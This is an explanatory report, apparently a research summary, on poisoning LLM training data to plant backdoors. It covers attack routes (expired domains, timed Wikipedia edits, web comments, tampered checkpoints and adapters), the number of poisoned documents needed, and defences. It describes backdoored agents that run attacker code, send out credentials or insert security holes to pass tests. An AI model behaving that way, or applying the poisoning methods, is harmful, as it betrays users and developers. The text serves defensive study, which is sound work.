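# Training-data poisoning of large language models, and whether refreshing defences on a schedule helps

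## What is training-data poisoning, and what does it mean to refresh a defence?

Data poisoning means placing text in a model's training data to change what the model learns. A large language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from an enormous body of writing and uses them to produce text. Nobody reads most of that writing before training starts. An attacker who gets suitable documents into the training data can leave the finished model with a backdoor, which is a learned behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The attacker needs no access to the model or to the developer's computers. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, define data poisoning simply by the attacker's control over part of the training data.

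A backdoor can go unnoticed for a long time, which is a reason to refresh defences at regular intervals, as people do with antivirus software. "Refresh" can refer to several different operations, and some of them leave a backdoored model unchanged.

### How developers build a model, and where outsiders can reach it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, divides model development into stages. Developers first collect text from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out material they don't want. Outsiders can influence this stage most easily. Anyone who can publish a blog post can write something that might end up in training data, as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, notes in its account of a poisoning study it ran with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

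An attacker who publishes a page can't be sure that it will end up in a model's training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker's influence as indirect and probabilistic, because the attacker cannot choose which pages a crawler copies or which copies pass the filters. However, the attacker can download the filtering tools that some developers release and test a text on them before publishing it.

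The next step is pretraining, the first and largest training stage. The model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and the training software adjusts its weights (the numerical strengths of its internal connections) to improve the predictions. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. During pretraining, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, from which training can resume. Outsiders take no direct part in pretraining, but if their text is in the data, it shapes the weights like any other text.

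Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant, or into an agent that can run commands and use other software. Developers fine-tune the model on example conversations, train it on people's preferences between answers, and reward it for completing tasks. The datasets are smaller and more carefully chosen than in pretraining, so fewer people can tamper with them. Some still can, and *The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) considers an attacker who is a contractor, an annotator or the supplier of a dataset. Some developers also start from a model that another organisation trained. That organisation could have tampered with the weights directly, which Vassilev and colleagues call model poisoning. The resulting backdoor may behave like one planted through training data, but the second developer could not have stopped it by filtering its own data.

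Finally, developers combine the model with other components, such as a chat interface, web access and input and output filters, and deploy the system. Outsiders can then reach it through the questions they type and the web pages it retrieves. Developers keep updating the system after release, usually by fine-tuning it further or connecting it to current databases, to avoid repeating pretraining. One pretraining run, including anything the model learned from poisoned pages, can therefore underlie a long series of product updates.

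### Trigger, payload and attack success rate

In an invented, harmless example, someone publishes a batch of web pages in which the words "purple umbrella" always come just before a rhyming passage. A developer's crawler copies the pages, and the developer trains a cooking assistant on them. The assistant answers normally when a user asks how long to boil an egg, but it answers in rhyming couplets if the question includes "purple umbrella". The phrase is the trigger, the rhyme is the payload, and the learned link between them is the backdoor. A trigger can also be a date, the length of the input or some other feature that no one would think of as a code word.

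*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a harmless backdoor in a real model, Gaperon-8B, which learned during pretraining to switch from English to French after a particular Latin phrase. Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a harmful backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They built agents that respond to a trigger by downloading and running a program of the attacker's choice.

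The usual measure of how well a backdoor works is the attack success rate, the share of triggered tests in which the payload appears. This rate is not enough by itself, because a model that rhymed in every response would score 100%. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the full paper on the study that Anthropic describes, therefore adds two measures. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered tests in which the model behaves normally. Near-trigger accuracy is the same share for inputs that contain a lookalike of the trigger, such as "purple parasol". An attacker wants all three to be high, because somebody will notice a backdoor that goes off by accident.

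The measured success rate also depends heavily on how many attempts are counted. Souly and colleagues report the percentage of individual outputs that show the payload. For their headline figures, Hu and colleagues instead give the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and count a success if the payload appears at least once, because a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one hit. If a payload appears in any single attempt with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one appearance in 32 attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)³². A backdoor with *p* = 2% would therefore have a success rate of 2% under the first rule and about 48% under the second.

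### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Developers test models on large sets of questions before release. None of the questions for the cooking assistant mentions a purple umbrella, so it answers them all in prose and passes. Guessing the trigger doesn't help much either, because trying every two-word phrase from a vocabulary of 50,000 words would take 2.5 billion prompts and would still miss three-word triggers.

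To measure how completely a backdoor can escape this kind of testing, Hu and colleagues trained poisoned and clean versions of the same models from scratch and compared them on standard benchmarks. At the largest size, 4 billion weights, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%. The poisoned agents never produced the payload on an ordinary set of command-line tasks. These models are small by current standards, but there is no obvious reason why a backdoor in a larger model would show up on questions that lack the trigger.

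Even a tester who knew the trigger could miss the attack by testing too early. In the same experiments, the attack success rate was low straight after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the tests. The rate rose after fine-tuning on clean data taught the model that format. A good test result for a pretrained model is therefore weak evidence that the assistant later built from it is safe.

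An effective trigger only has to be rare where the testing happens. One of Hu and colleagues' triggers is a file path containing a company's name, which is ordinary on that company's machines and rare nearly everywhere else. Vassilev and colleagues give a stricter requirement in their glossary, that a trigger must be rare in normal operation because users would otherwise grow suspicious.

### Poisoned training data is different from malicious text in use

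Data poisoning differs from indirect prompt injection, though people often confuse the two. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that a finished model will process. Suppose the cooking assistant looks up a recipe online and the page contains a hidden instruction to answer in rhyme. The user gets the same couplets, but the model's weights have not changed, so the behaviour stops when the page is gone. An assistant with a backdoor would go on rhyming even if the original poisoned pages vanished from the web.

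Vassilev and colleagues distinguish a poisoner, who controls training data, from a prompt injector, who controls a resource that the system takes in as it runs. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that an injected instruction has to arrive while the model is working, whereas an attacker who poisons fine-tuning data plants the backdoor beforehand.

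One attack can combine the two. An attacker might poison the training data and later put the trigger on a web page that the agent is likely to visit. The page need not contain any instruction, so a filter that looks for suspicious commands would not flag it. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoored agents, makes the related point that cleaning the input cannot remove such a backdoor unless the defender knows the trigger.

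### The life of a hidden attack

Here is how the purple umbrella attack might unfold. The dates are as invented as the attack.

| Date | Event | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | The attacker publishes the poisoned pages | Not yet open |
| June to August | The developer trains the model on a crawl that includes them | Not yet open |
| 1 October | The developer deploys the assistant | Opens |
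| 1 October to 20 January | The backdoor lies dormant, as no one types the trigger | Open |
| 20 January | A user mentions a purple umbrella and the payload appears | Open |
| 2 February | The developer discovers the backdoor | Open |
| 9 February | The developer releases a protection that works | Closes |

The exposure window is the time from when a backdoored model is deployed until a working protection is in place, which here is 131 days. The first 111 days count even though nothing bad happened, because the attacker could have used the trigger on any of them. Another 13 days passed between the first rhyme and its discovery, and the developer spent the last seven preparing the protection.

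These events can happen in a different order. A scan might reveal the backdoor while it is still dormant, or nobody might ever find it. A protection can also come before discovery. If the assistant had launched with a rule that happened to block the payload, the window for that payload would have had zero length, and the developer might never have learned why the rule was useful.

Attackers can partly control how long each part lasts. In *SilentCall*, the trigger is the current date as the system reports it, so the backdoor stays dormant until the chosen year and then activates without further help. It secretly sends out login credentials while the user gets the usual reply, which slows discovery. In Hu and colleagues' attack, the attacker can replace the downloaded program at any time, so the damage can change long after the training data are fixed.

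### Five things that "refresh" can mean

Updating the filters on training data affects only models that have not yet been trained. A better filter installed in November does nothing for an assistant that went live in October, though it may protect the next model. Filters improve when somebody finds a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues describe a technique called poison forensics, which traces an attack back to the training documents responsible, so that the developer knows what to remove.

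Updating the rules that screen a live system's inputs, outputs and actions can close the exposure window directly, at any point after deployment. How much a developer must know in advance depends on the rule. Deleting "purple umbrella" from questions requires knowing the trigger, and blocking verse requires some idea of the payload. Requiring a person to approve every grocery order needs neither, but it only covers payloads that place orders. Hu and colleagues favour checks on actions for agents like theirs, because the agent must eventually run a command whatever the trigger was, and because stripping ordinary file paths out of requests would make the agent much less useful. The backdoor remains in the weights, so the window reopens if someone switches the rule off or reuses the model in a product that lacks it.

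Scanning the model again with new detectors can reveal poisoning sooner, but it protects no one until the developer acts on the result. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and none of 13 clean ones, without knowing the trigger in advance. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, presents a detector that looks for traces of the trigger in the weights, without running the model. It recovered part of the trigger phrase in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors.

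A decent argument for repeating such scans, a version of which Anthropic makes, is that the attacker has to choose the poison first, and the defender can study the data and the trained model afterwards. A model that passed every scan available in October may fail one invented in November. The defender's advantage shrinks if the attacker can anticipate the detector. Khilar found that an attacker who adapts the fine-tuning to the new method cuts that method's recoveries to 0 of 16. However, that attacker controls the training process, unlike someone who only posts text on the web.

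None of these operations changes the model's weights, but continuing to train an existing checkpoint on clean data does. This training can act on the backdoor itself at any time after the poison has entered the model, including before deployment. Souly and colleagues found that it slowly weakened their backdoor. For users, the exposure window closes only once the payload is gone and the developer has replaced the deployed version with the new one.

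Retraining from scratch also changes the weights, by replacing them all, and Graf and colleagues warn that poisoned pretraining data may require it. The result depends on what is in the data the second time. If the purple umbrella pages are still there, the new model can learn to rhyme just as the old one did. Since pretraining alone takes weeks or months, the developer also has to decide whether to put a screening rule in front of the live assistant in the meantime, take it offline, or leave it running as it is.

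## How does poisoned text reach a model's training data?

Most experiments on poisoning start with the poison already in the training data. Hu and colleagues, for example, mixed their documents into the pretraining text and assumed that a real attacker could get them there. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They found two ways an outsider with little money or skill could place chosen content in datasets that people use. Both take advantage of when web content is copied.

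### Buying expired web addresses

Some datasets are too large or too legally risky to distribute as files. Their maintainers instead publish an index of web addresses, with a label or caption for each, and anyone who wants the dataset downloads the content from those addresses. That content can change after the index is published. Domain names are rented, and when an owner stops paying, someone else can take over the name. The new owner then controls what later downloaders receive from that domain.

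Carlini and colleagues examined ten image datasets of this kind. They estimated that, at 2023 prices, $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in each one. In LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, that is roughly 40,000 images. Older datasets are easier targets because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones are vulnerable too. Another collection, COYO-700M, took nearly a year to collect, so on the day it came out, expired domains costing less than $1,000 already hosted 0.1% of its images.

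An expired address is only useful to an attacker if people still download from it. To check, the researchers bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests that came in. They counted a download only when one computer requested at least 90% of the addresses they controlled in that dataset, which excluded most ordinary web crawlers. In six months they saw more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though they returned only an error message each time. They then replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. The attack succeeded 60% of the time in making the model misclassify a chosen picture the way they wanted.

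All of this evidence concerns images. The same trick should work on any dataset that consists of an index, including one for text. However, many language model developers use snapshots, in which someone else has already copied the pages. Buying a domain after that doesn't change the snapshot, though it could affect the next one.

The proposed fix is to publish a cryptographic hash of each file along with its address. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, and any change to the file changes the fingerprint. The downloader can then discard any file that no longer matches its published hash. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six of the datasets started to supply hashes, and the researchers added a hash check to the most popular download tool.

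Hash checks discard a lot of good data, because resizing an image changes its hash just as poisoning does. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million. It would also miss any page that an attacker had poisoned before the maintainer indexed it.

### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

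Wikipedia looks like a harder target. Anyone can edit it, but volunteers make half of their reversions within about five minutes of the edit. An attacker who edits at random moments will usually be too early or too late to affect a dataset.

Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying the live site and publishes complete snapshots instead, so developers train on those. If a bad edit is present when the snapshot software copies an article, the edit stays in that snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer removes it from the site a minute later.

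An attacker can predict that moment quite well. The English snapshots begin on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs work through the articles in order of their ID numbers, and the job takes nearly a day. Wikimedia, the organisation that runs the site, publishes the start time, and the pace hardly varies from one snapshot to the next. Carlini and colleagues therefore estimated the copying time *t* of an article *i* like this:

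*t*ᵢ ≈ *t*₀ + (*t*ᵢ,prev − *t*₀,prev)

Here *t*₀ is the time the new snapshot starts, and the part in brackets is how long the previous snapshot took to reach the same article. If it took nine hours last time, the prediction is about nine hours this time. Most of these predictions were right to within about half an hour.

The attacker still has to choose when to edit. An edit made too late misses the snapshot, and volunteers may revert one made too early. Carlini and colleagues used the errors in their snapshot-time predictions and 18 months of Wikipedia's edit history to find the best time to edit. They estimated that an attacker who tried each English article once could poison 6.5% of them. The share of Wikipedia's text poisoned would be far smaller, since one altered sentence is enough for an article to count.

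An attacker is unlikely to reach 6.5% in practice, because an account that edited every article would quickly run into rate limits and bans. On the other hand, the calculation uses pessimistic assumptions about the attacker's timing and allows only one try per article, which lower the estimate. The researchers made no edits, for ethical reasons, so their work did not demonstrate the attack.

A realistic attacker would also want far fewer articles. If each edit has a 6.5% chance of reaching the snapshot, the attacker would need about 3,800 edits to get 250 poisoned articles into it.

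Wikipedia's smaller editions are often easier to poison because their snapshots finish sooner and run at a steadier pace, which makes the timing more predictable. Across the other languages they analysed, Carlini and colleagues estimated that a median of 8.2% of articles could be poisoned, with a high of 25.3%. The effect on a model depends on how much of its training data comes from Wikipedia. Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, a language model from 2018, but Graf and colleagues report that it makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open pretraining collection.

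One remedy is to copy the articles in random order, so that an attacker can't predict when a given article will be copied. Carlini and colleagues put the average time to revert vandalism at 2.5 hours. The typical time is five minutes, but a minority of very slow reversions raises the average. If the copying took 24 hours, a bad edit that lasted 2.5 hours would have about a 10% chance (2.5/24) of being copied.

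Wikipedia could also wait after copying the articles, then apply any corrections trusted editors had made in the meantime before publishing the snapshot. Extending the review period from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Both remedies remove the advantage attackers get from a predictable timetable, and predictability also matters when defenders schedule their own refreshes. Neither helps much with articles that few people watch or edits that look reasonable to a human reader.

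### Posting comments across the web

These remedies don't carry over to Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3. There is no trusted earlier version of most web pages to compare with, and no community of editors to revert bad changes. Graf and colleagues studied an attacker who uses software to post comments on large numbers of other people's pages. Their method, HALFLIFE, estimates the chance that a comment aimed at a randomly chosen page will end up in the finished training data:

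P(included) = P(attacker can post) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

They estimated the first term from 181,857 pages in a Common Crawl archive. To estimate the rest, they replaced real comments in saved pages with poisoned ones averaging about 37 words, then ran the pages through the tools that Dolma 3's developers used.

| Stage | What has to happen | Share that passes |
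|---|---|---|
| Posting | The page has comments | 3.4% |
| Text extraction | The comment appears in the plain text taken from the page | 71.9% |
| Rule-based filters | The page passes checks on length, repetition and blocked addresses | 28.8% |
| Language filters | The page counts as English | 40.4% |
| Quality filter | The page scores high enough for its topic | 47.1% |
| All stages together | | 0.13% |

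The three filters together let through 5.5% of pages with poisoned comments and a similar share, 7.2%, of pages with their original comments. The filters judge whole pages, so a short comment makes little difference to the result. Graf and colleagues also simulated an attacker with access to the filters, who had a language model rewrite the poison over several rounds using the filters' feedback. The rewriting did not significantly improve the poison's survival rate.

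The posting stage is the weakest part of the estimate, because a page that displays comments won't necessarily accept one from a stranger. In a separate count of comment platforms, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, about 23%, allowed posting without an account. Applying that share would cut the overall figure from 0.13% to about 0.03%. That may be too low, since an attacker can create accounts. Moderation and spam protection would lower it again, but neither can be seen in a saved copy of a page. The researchers posted comments only to test sites on their own machines.

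For an attacker who chooses targets carefully, though, 0.13% is too low, because it includes pages without comments, which such an attacker would skip. Once a comment is up, its chance of reaching the training data is 71.9% × 5.5%, or about 4%. Graf and colleagues calculate that an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents, which Souly and colleagues found enough for a simple backdoor, would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages. On the same figures, about 6,300 comments that stayed up would be enough.

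Comments could also affect what a model learns. Graf and colleagues trained small models on data in which 0.1% of the text was poison favouring one company over a competitor. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of tests, against 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, the gap shrank from 19 points to 2.6. The poison had no trigger, so the experiment is evidence that comments can shift a model's preferences, but only indirect evidence that they can plant a backdoor.

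A backdoor might be harder to deliver this way if the developer uses a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this, claims about the favoured company survived in 65.3% of documents, but a meaningless trigger string survived in only 6.7%. The most effective poison in Hu and colleagues' experiments describes the trigger and payload in ordinary prose, which might survive rewriting better, though neither study tested that.

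Advertising did not work as a route into training data. An attacker can pay to place text on thousands of sites, but Common Crawl saves each page before the adverts load. Graf and colleagues found no text adverts in more than a million advertising slots in the archive. Even when they loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, they found no advertisers' text in the part of the page that a text extractor reads.

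Developers could block much of the poisoned text that arrives through comments by removing comments before training or filtering them separately from the main article. They could also compare copies of a page from different crawls and treat newly added comments with more suspicion.

### Tampering with fine-tuning data and human feedback

A contractor who writes fine-tuning examples can submit poisoned text directly, without relying on a crawler to collect it. The examples go into a small dataset, where each one has more influence than a web page has in pretraining. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which as few as 100 poisoned examples let an attacker use trigger phrases to manipulate a model's predictions on other tasks. That result covers only the effect of the examples once they are in the dataset. Whether a contractor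 could get that many past a developer's reviewers depends on how carefully the reviewers check and whether the examples look odd.

Human feedback gives an attacker less freedom. Raters usually choose between answers that the model has written, so a malicious rater can't write the payload directly. They would have to keep choosing the worse answer whenever the trigger appeared. Some prompts would also need to contain the trigger, which a rater who writes prompts could arrange. If a developer trains on ratings from the public, ordinary users could try the same attack, although each would control only a small share of the data. Hu and colleagues kept their preference data clean, so their results don't show whether poisoning the feedback would work. The case that it would work rests on the mechanism and deserves less confidence than the case for poisoned fine-tuning examples.

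### Sharing poisoned datasets, checkpoints and adapters

Many developers build on datasets and models that others have published. Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in their post *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can cause coding agents to run an attacker's code.

To poison a shared dataset, an attacker has to publish one that developers will adopt or change one they already use. Public code is a natural target because developers train coding models on it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* describes TrojanPuzzle, an attack that plants examples in code repositories so that a coding assistant trained on them recommends insecure code for particular tasks.

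Model poisoning, which tampers with a saved model (a checkpoint) rather than its training data, requires different access. The attacker must either persuade developers to download the tampered model or break into the place where they store their own. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes a technique called Lazarus that needs no training. Microsoft's researchers altered fewer than ten rarely active neurons (small computing units inside the model) so that the neurons would detect a trigger and force the model to output the attacker's command.

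Lazarus leaves traces because it makes large changes to a model's weights in a few places, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model. Microsoft recommends comparing each checkpoint with the model it supposedly came from, before deployment and after every update. The comparison is reliable only if the developer has the original weights, which is a good reason to keep them. As of November 2026, Microsoft had not seen attackers use the technique.

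Developers also share adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves without replacing it. *Kerkoporta* (2026) uses LoRA, a common method for training adapters, to implant a backdoor in two models, with 4 billion and 9 billion weights. Its evaluation covers three coding tools, including Claude Code and Codex. The attack adds a stage of reinforcement learning on 100 to 200 programming tasks, which ran on four high-end chips for each model. A small company or a determined group could afford that hardware. The study distinguishes between producing a payload and completing the attack, because a faulty command may do nothing.

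Even a shared benchmark can lead coding agents that revise their own tools and instructions to write insecure code. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) gave such agents programming tests that they could pass only by putting a security hole in their code. In the best case for the attacker, an agent went on to put the hole in 12 of 30 new programs. The result was fragile, since the same model developed a tool for this in only one of two runs. The model's weights did not change, so restoring the agent's original tools and instructions should undo the damage without retraining.

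### Attempts outside the laboratory

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used the expired-domain attack. They searched two datasets for domains that had changed hands and whose images had also changed. One domain fitted the pattern, but its new owner was a speculator who answered every image request with an advert. The researchers knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset in 2023, though their search covered only expired domains.

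People have since begun openly trying to poison models. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, from August 2026, describes an online campaign, partly in protest, to feed future models misleading or corrupted material until they become less useful. The campaign's existence doesn't establish that any of this material reached a training set or changed a model. Sheer volume may not achieve much either. Carlini and colleagues point out that large models cope well with random errors in their data, and that a small amount of text designed for a specific purpose is more dangerous.

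Attackers have had more obvious success with ordinary software. On 17 November 2026, someone published two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's package for building AI agents, which has more than 190,000 downloads a month. *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the added code copied login credentials, including those for Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. This was not data poisoning, and the article gives no sign that the thieves altered a model. But someone could use a stolen login with the right permissions to replace a dataset or checkpoint that other developers trust, and many supply-chain attacks need this kind of access.

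To prove that poison had changed a deployed model, an investigator would have to reproduce the behaviour with web access switched off, to rule out the influence of text the chatbot had just read online. They would also have to find the poison in the training data and, ideally, compare the model with one trained without it. Hu and colleagues could make that comparison, and their clean models never produced the payload. None of the incidents above has this kind of evidence. Its absence is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders can rarely inspect a commercial model's training data and a successful attacker would have good reason to keep quiet.

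## How many poisoned documents are enough?

Researchers who studied pretraining poison used to assume that an attacker controls a certain percentage of the data. Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues in which the attacker controlled 0.1% of the training text. Developers usually train larger models on more text, so an attacker who needs a fixed percentage must supply more documents. At 0.1%, an attacker would need about 7,000 documents of 1,680 tokens (words or parts of words) each to poison a model trained on 12 billion tokens, and about 155,000 to poison one trained on 260 billion. Under this assumption, large models are fairly safe because so much clean text surrounds the poison.

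Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of documents might be enough instead, however much clean text there is.

### The pretraining experiment

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule of thumb for making good use of a computing budget. In separate runs, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. This gave eight combinations of model and dataset, with datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and trained every version three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

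The backdoor was supposed to make a poisoned model produce random text when a passage ended with the trigger, and continue the passage normally otherwise. This behaviour is fairly harmless for a backdoor, but it is practical to study because researchers can measure it in a pretrained model without fine-tuning the model first.

They measured it using perplexity, which is high when a model's output consists of tokens that the model itself considered unlikely. For an output of *N* tokens, where the model gave the *i*th token a probability of *p*ᵢ,

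perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and compared the average perplexities. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text was noticeably garbled by that point.

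The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. In Anthropic's published charts, the effect was weakest in the smallest model, an increase of about 240, while the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter models reached 400 to 500. Using 500 documents made the four sizes behave more alike but didn't make the larger models' output any more random.

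The 250 poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total. That was 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model, and 0.0035% of the standard 12 billion used to train the 600-million-parameter model. The larger model was not much harder to poison even though poison made up a much smaller share of its data, so that share did not decide the outcome.

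The timing also suggests that the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents. In the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models, the backdoor began to appear after the model had seen roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, whether the dataset contained 250 or 500 of them. The runs with 100 documents may therefore have had slightly too few. Souly and colleagues tested no counts between 100 and 250, so the minimum for this payload could be well below 250.

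### Other payloads and fine-tuning

Gibberish is a crude payload, so the researchers also tested a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German. They used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and resumed its pretraining from a published checkpoint at the halfway point, adding poison at rates from 0.1% to 5%. At lower rates, the model had to train on more text before the backdoor worked, but it needed about the same number of poisoned examples.

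Another test produced a strong backdoor with about 4,100 poisoned examples rather than 250. The researchers started from three Pythia checkpoints, taken about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through and almost at the end, and trained each on batches that contained only poison. (A batch is the group of examples that the training software processes before it adjusts the weights.) Four batches of 1,024 examples each were enough at all three checkpoints, so the amount of clean text each model had already been trained on made little difference.

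The amount of clean data also made little difference in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They found the same pattern with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through the company's public service. The attack needed more poisoned examples on GPT-3.5-turbo than on Llama, and the researchers couldn't work out why because the service's details are secret.

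They also gave GPT-3.5-turbo the German backdoor. It reached an attack success rate above 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples altogether. The researchers fitted a formula to these runs, where *n* is the size of the dataset and *β* is the number of poisoned examples:

attack success rate ≈ (2/*n*)^(0.9^*β*)

Solving this for an 80% success rate gives about 32 poisoned examples when *n* is 1,000 and about 37 when *n* is 100,000, so an attacker needs only about five more examples when there is a hundred times as much data. The real runs needed more, between 50 and 90, perhaps because the published constants are rounded. The formula is therefore better evidence that the number needed grows slowly with the amount of data than it is for any particular count. Souly and colleagues also warn that other formulas could fit their data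 about as well.

The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, mattered much more than the amount of clean data. Lowering the learning rate setting for GPT-3.5-turbo from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. An attacker who only supplies data doesn't control this setting and may not know it. The position of the poison can also matter, because many developers reduce the learning rate during fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues did this with Llama, poison placed at the very end had little effect.

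### Why the count could matter more than the share

The cooking assistant from earlier learned to rhyme after "purple umbrella". Adding a million recipes that never mention the phrase would make the poison rarer, but those recipes contain no evidence about what should follow the phrase. A million clean documents in which ordinary prose follows "purple umbrella" would give the model evidence against rhyming. This is a plausible explanation of the results, but Souly and colleagues did not test it.

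Souly and colleagues noticed that the model needed more poisoned examples in total when each batch contained more of them. They hypothesise that the model's weights have to be updated on poisoned data a certain number of times, so 50 poisoned examples in one batch would teach it less than 50 spread across many batches. That would explain why the test with entirely poisoned batches used so many examples. Poison scattered across the web would end up spread across many batches, which would help the attacker. They leave this hypothesis to future work.

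Larger models also tend to learn more from each example, which could offset any dilution from the extra clean text they train on. The main pretraining experiment can't fully separate the effects of model size and dilution, because the largest models also had the largest datasets. The runs with half and double the usual data separate them, but only for the two smaller models.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) is a theoretical analysis of how strong a trigger must be (how far it shifts the input) when a fraction *π* of one class of the training data is poisoned. It studies a classifier with a single artificial neuron. If the classifier can't learn new features, the required strength grows in proportion to *π*^(−1/2) as the fraction shrinks. If it can learn a feature that detects the trigger, the strength grows only as *π*^(−1/4). Making the poison 100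 times rarer therefore requires a trigger ten times stronger in the first case and only about three times stronger in the second.

The paper presents this mechanism as consistent with the results on language models. It explains why dilution might hinder an attacker less than expected, but in the paper's model dilution still hinders the attack, and a constant number of poisoned examples would eventually fail if the dataset kept growing and the trigger stayed the same. The paper confirms the pattern on artificial data and small image datasets, which are very different from the web pages used to train language models.

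The share of poison does matter when an attacker only wants to make a model worse at everything. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that, for random corruption with no trigger, the damage to a model's performance on clean text grows roughly as a power of the poison rate. In this case the clean text does contradict the poison, since both affect how the model writes in ordinary situations. A few hundred documents of random nonsense are therefore unlikely to noticeably harm a large model, though the same number with a consistent trigger might.

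### Clean data can strengthen a backdoor

Souly and colleagues found that adding clean data makes little difference, but Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where it makes a backdoor much stronger.

In one study's main experiment, researchers told a model to answer only in German and then had it continue lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. The lists contained no German. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, Qwen3-8B, on 5,000 of these poisoned lists, and it never answered ordinary questions in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the model had written without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name, the newly trained model answered in German 72% of the time if the question contained the original name, and never if it didn't. More training on the poisoned lists alone did not have this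 effect, and even 20 times as many of them produced German in at most 4% of answers.

Their explanation is that poisoned examples alone are ambiguous. Suppose the model attributes an amount *a* of the German to the task of continuing numbers and an amount *b* to the name. Every poisoned example contains both, so the data determine only the sum *a* + *b*. If the model attributes most of the effect to the task, the German does not appear when someone with that name asks about the weather. Clean number lists without the name show that *a* is close to zero, so *b* must account for the German. The researchers reproduce this behaviour in a simple regression model, but they present the explanation as possible, not proven.

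The effect also appears without hidden signals in numbers. Clarke and colleagues trained models to use obsolete nineteenth-century bird names, with a user's name as the trigger. With 600 poisoned examples alone, at most 10% of answers to other questions sounded like they came from the nineteenth century. When the researchers added 20,000 examples with modern bird names, this rose to 72% in Qwen3-8B and 77% in Gemma-3-4b-it. The number of poisoned examples still mattered, as the figure for Gemma was under 8% with only 100 of them in a dataset of the same total size.

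Attackers may still need a minimum number of examples, but these results suggest that clean data doesn't always dilute the poison. The clean examples that most strengthened the backdoor were very similar to the poisoned ones in task and format, while unrelated instruction data weakened it. A developer who tests a suspicious dataset by training a model on it alone could therefore conclude that it is harmless, then create a backdoor by mixing it with clean data of the same kind.

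Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments already included some of this contrast. For every harmful request that contained a trigger and received a harmful answer, their dataset had another that contained no trigger and received a refusal. Most developers would add such refusals themselves during safety training, so an attacker might not need to.

### Are larger models easier to poison?

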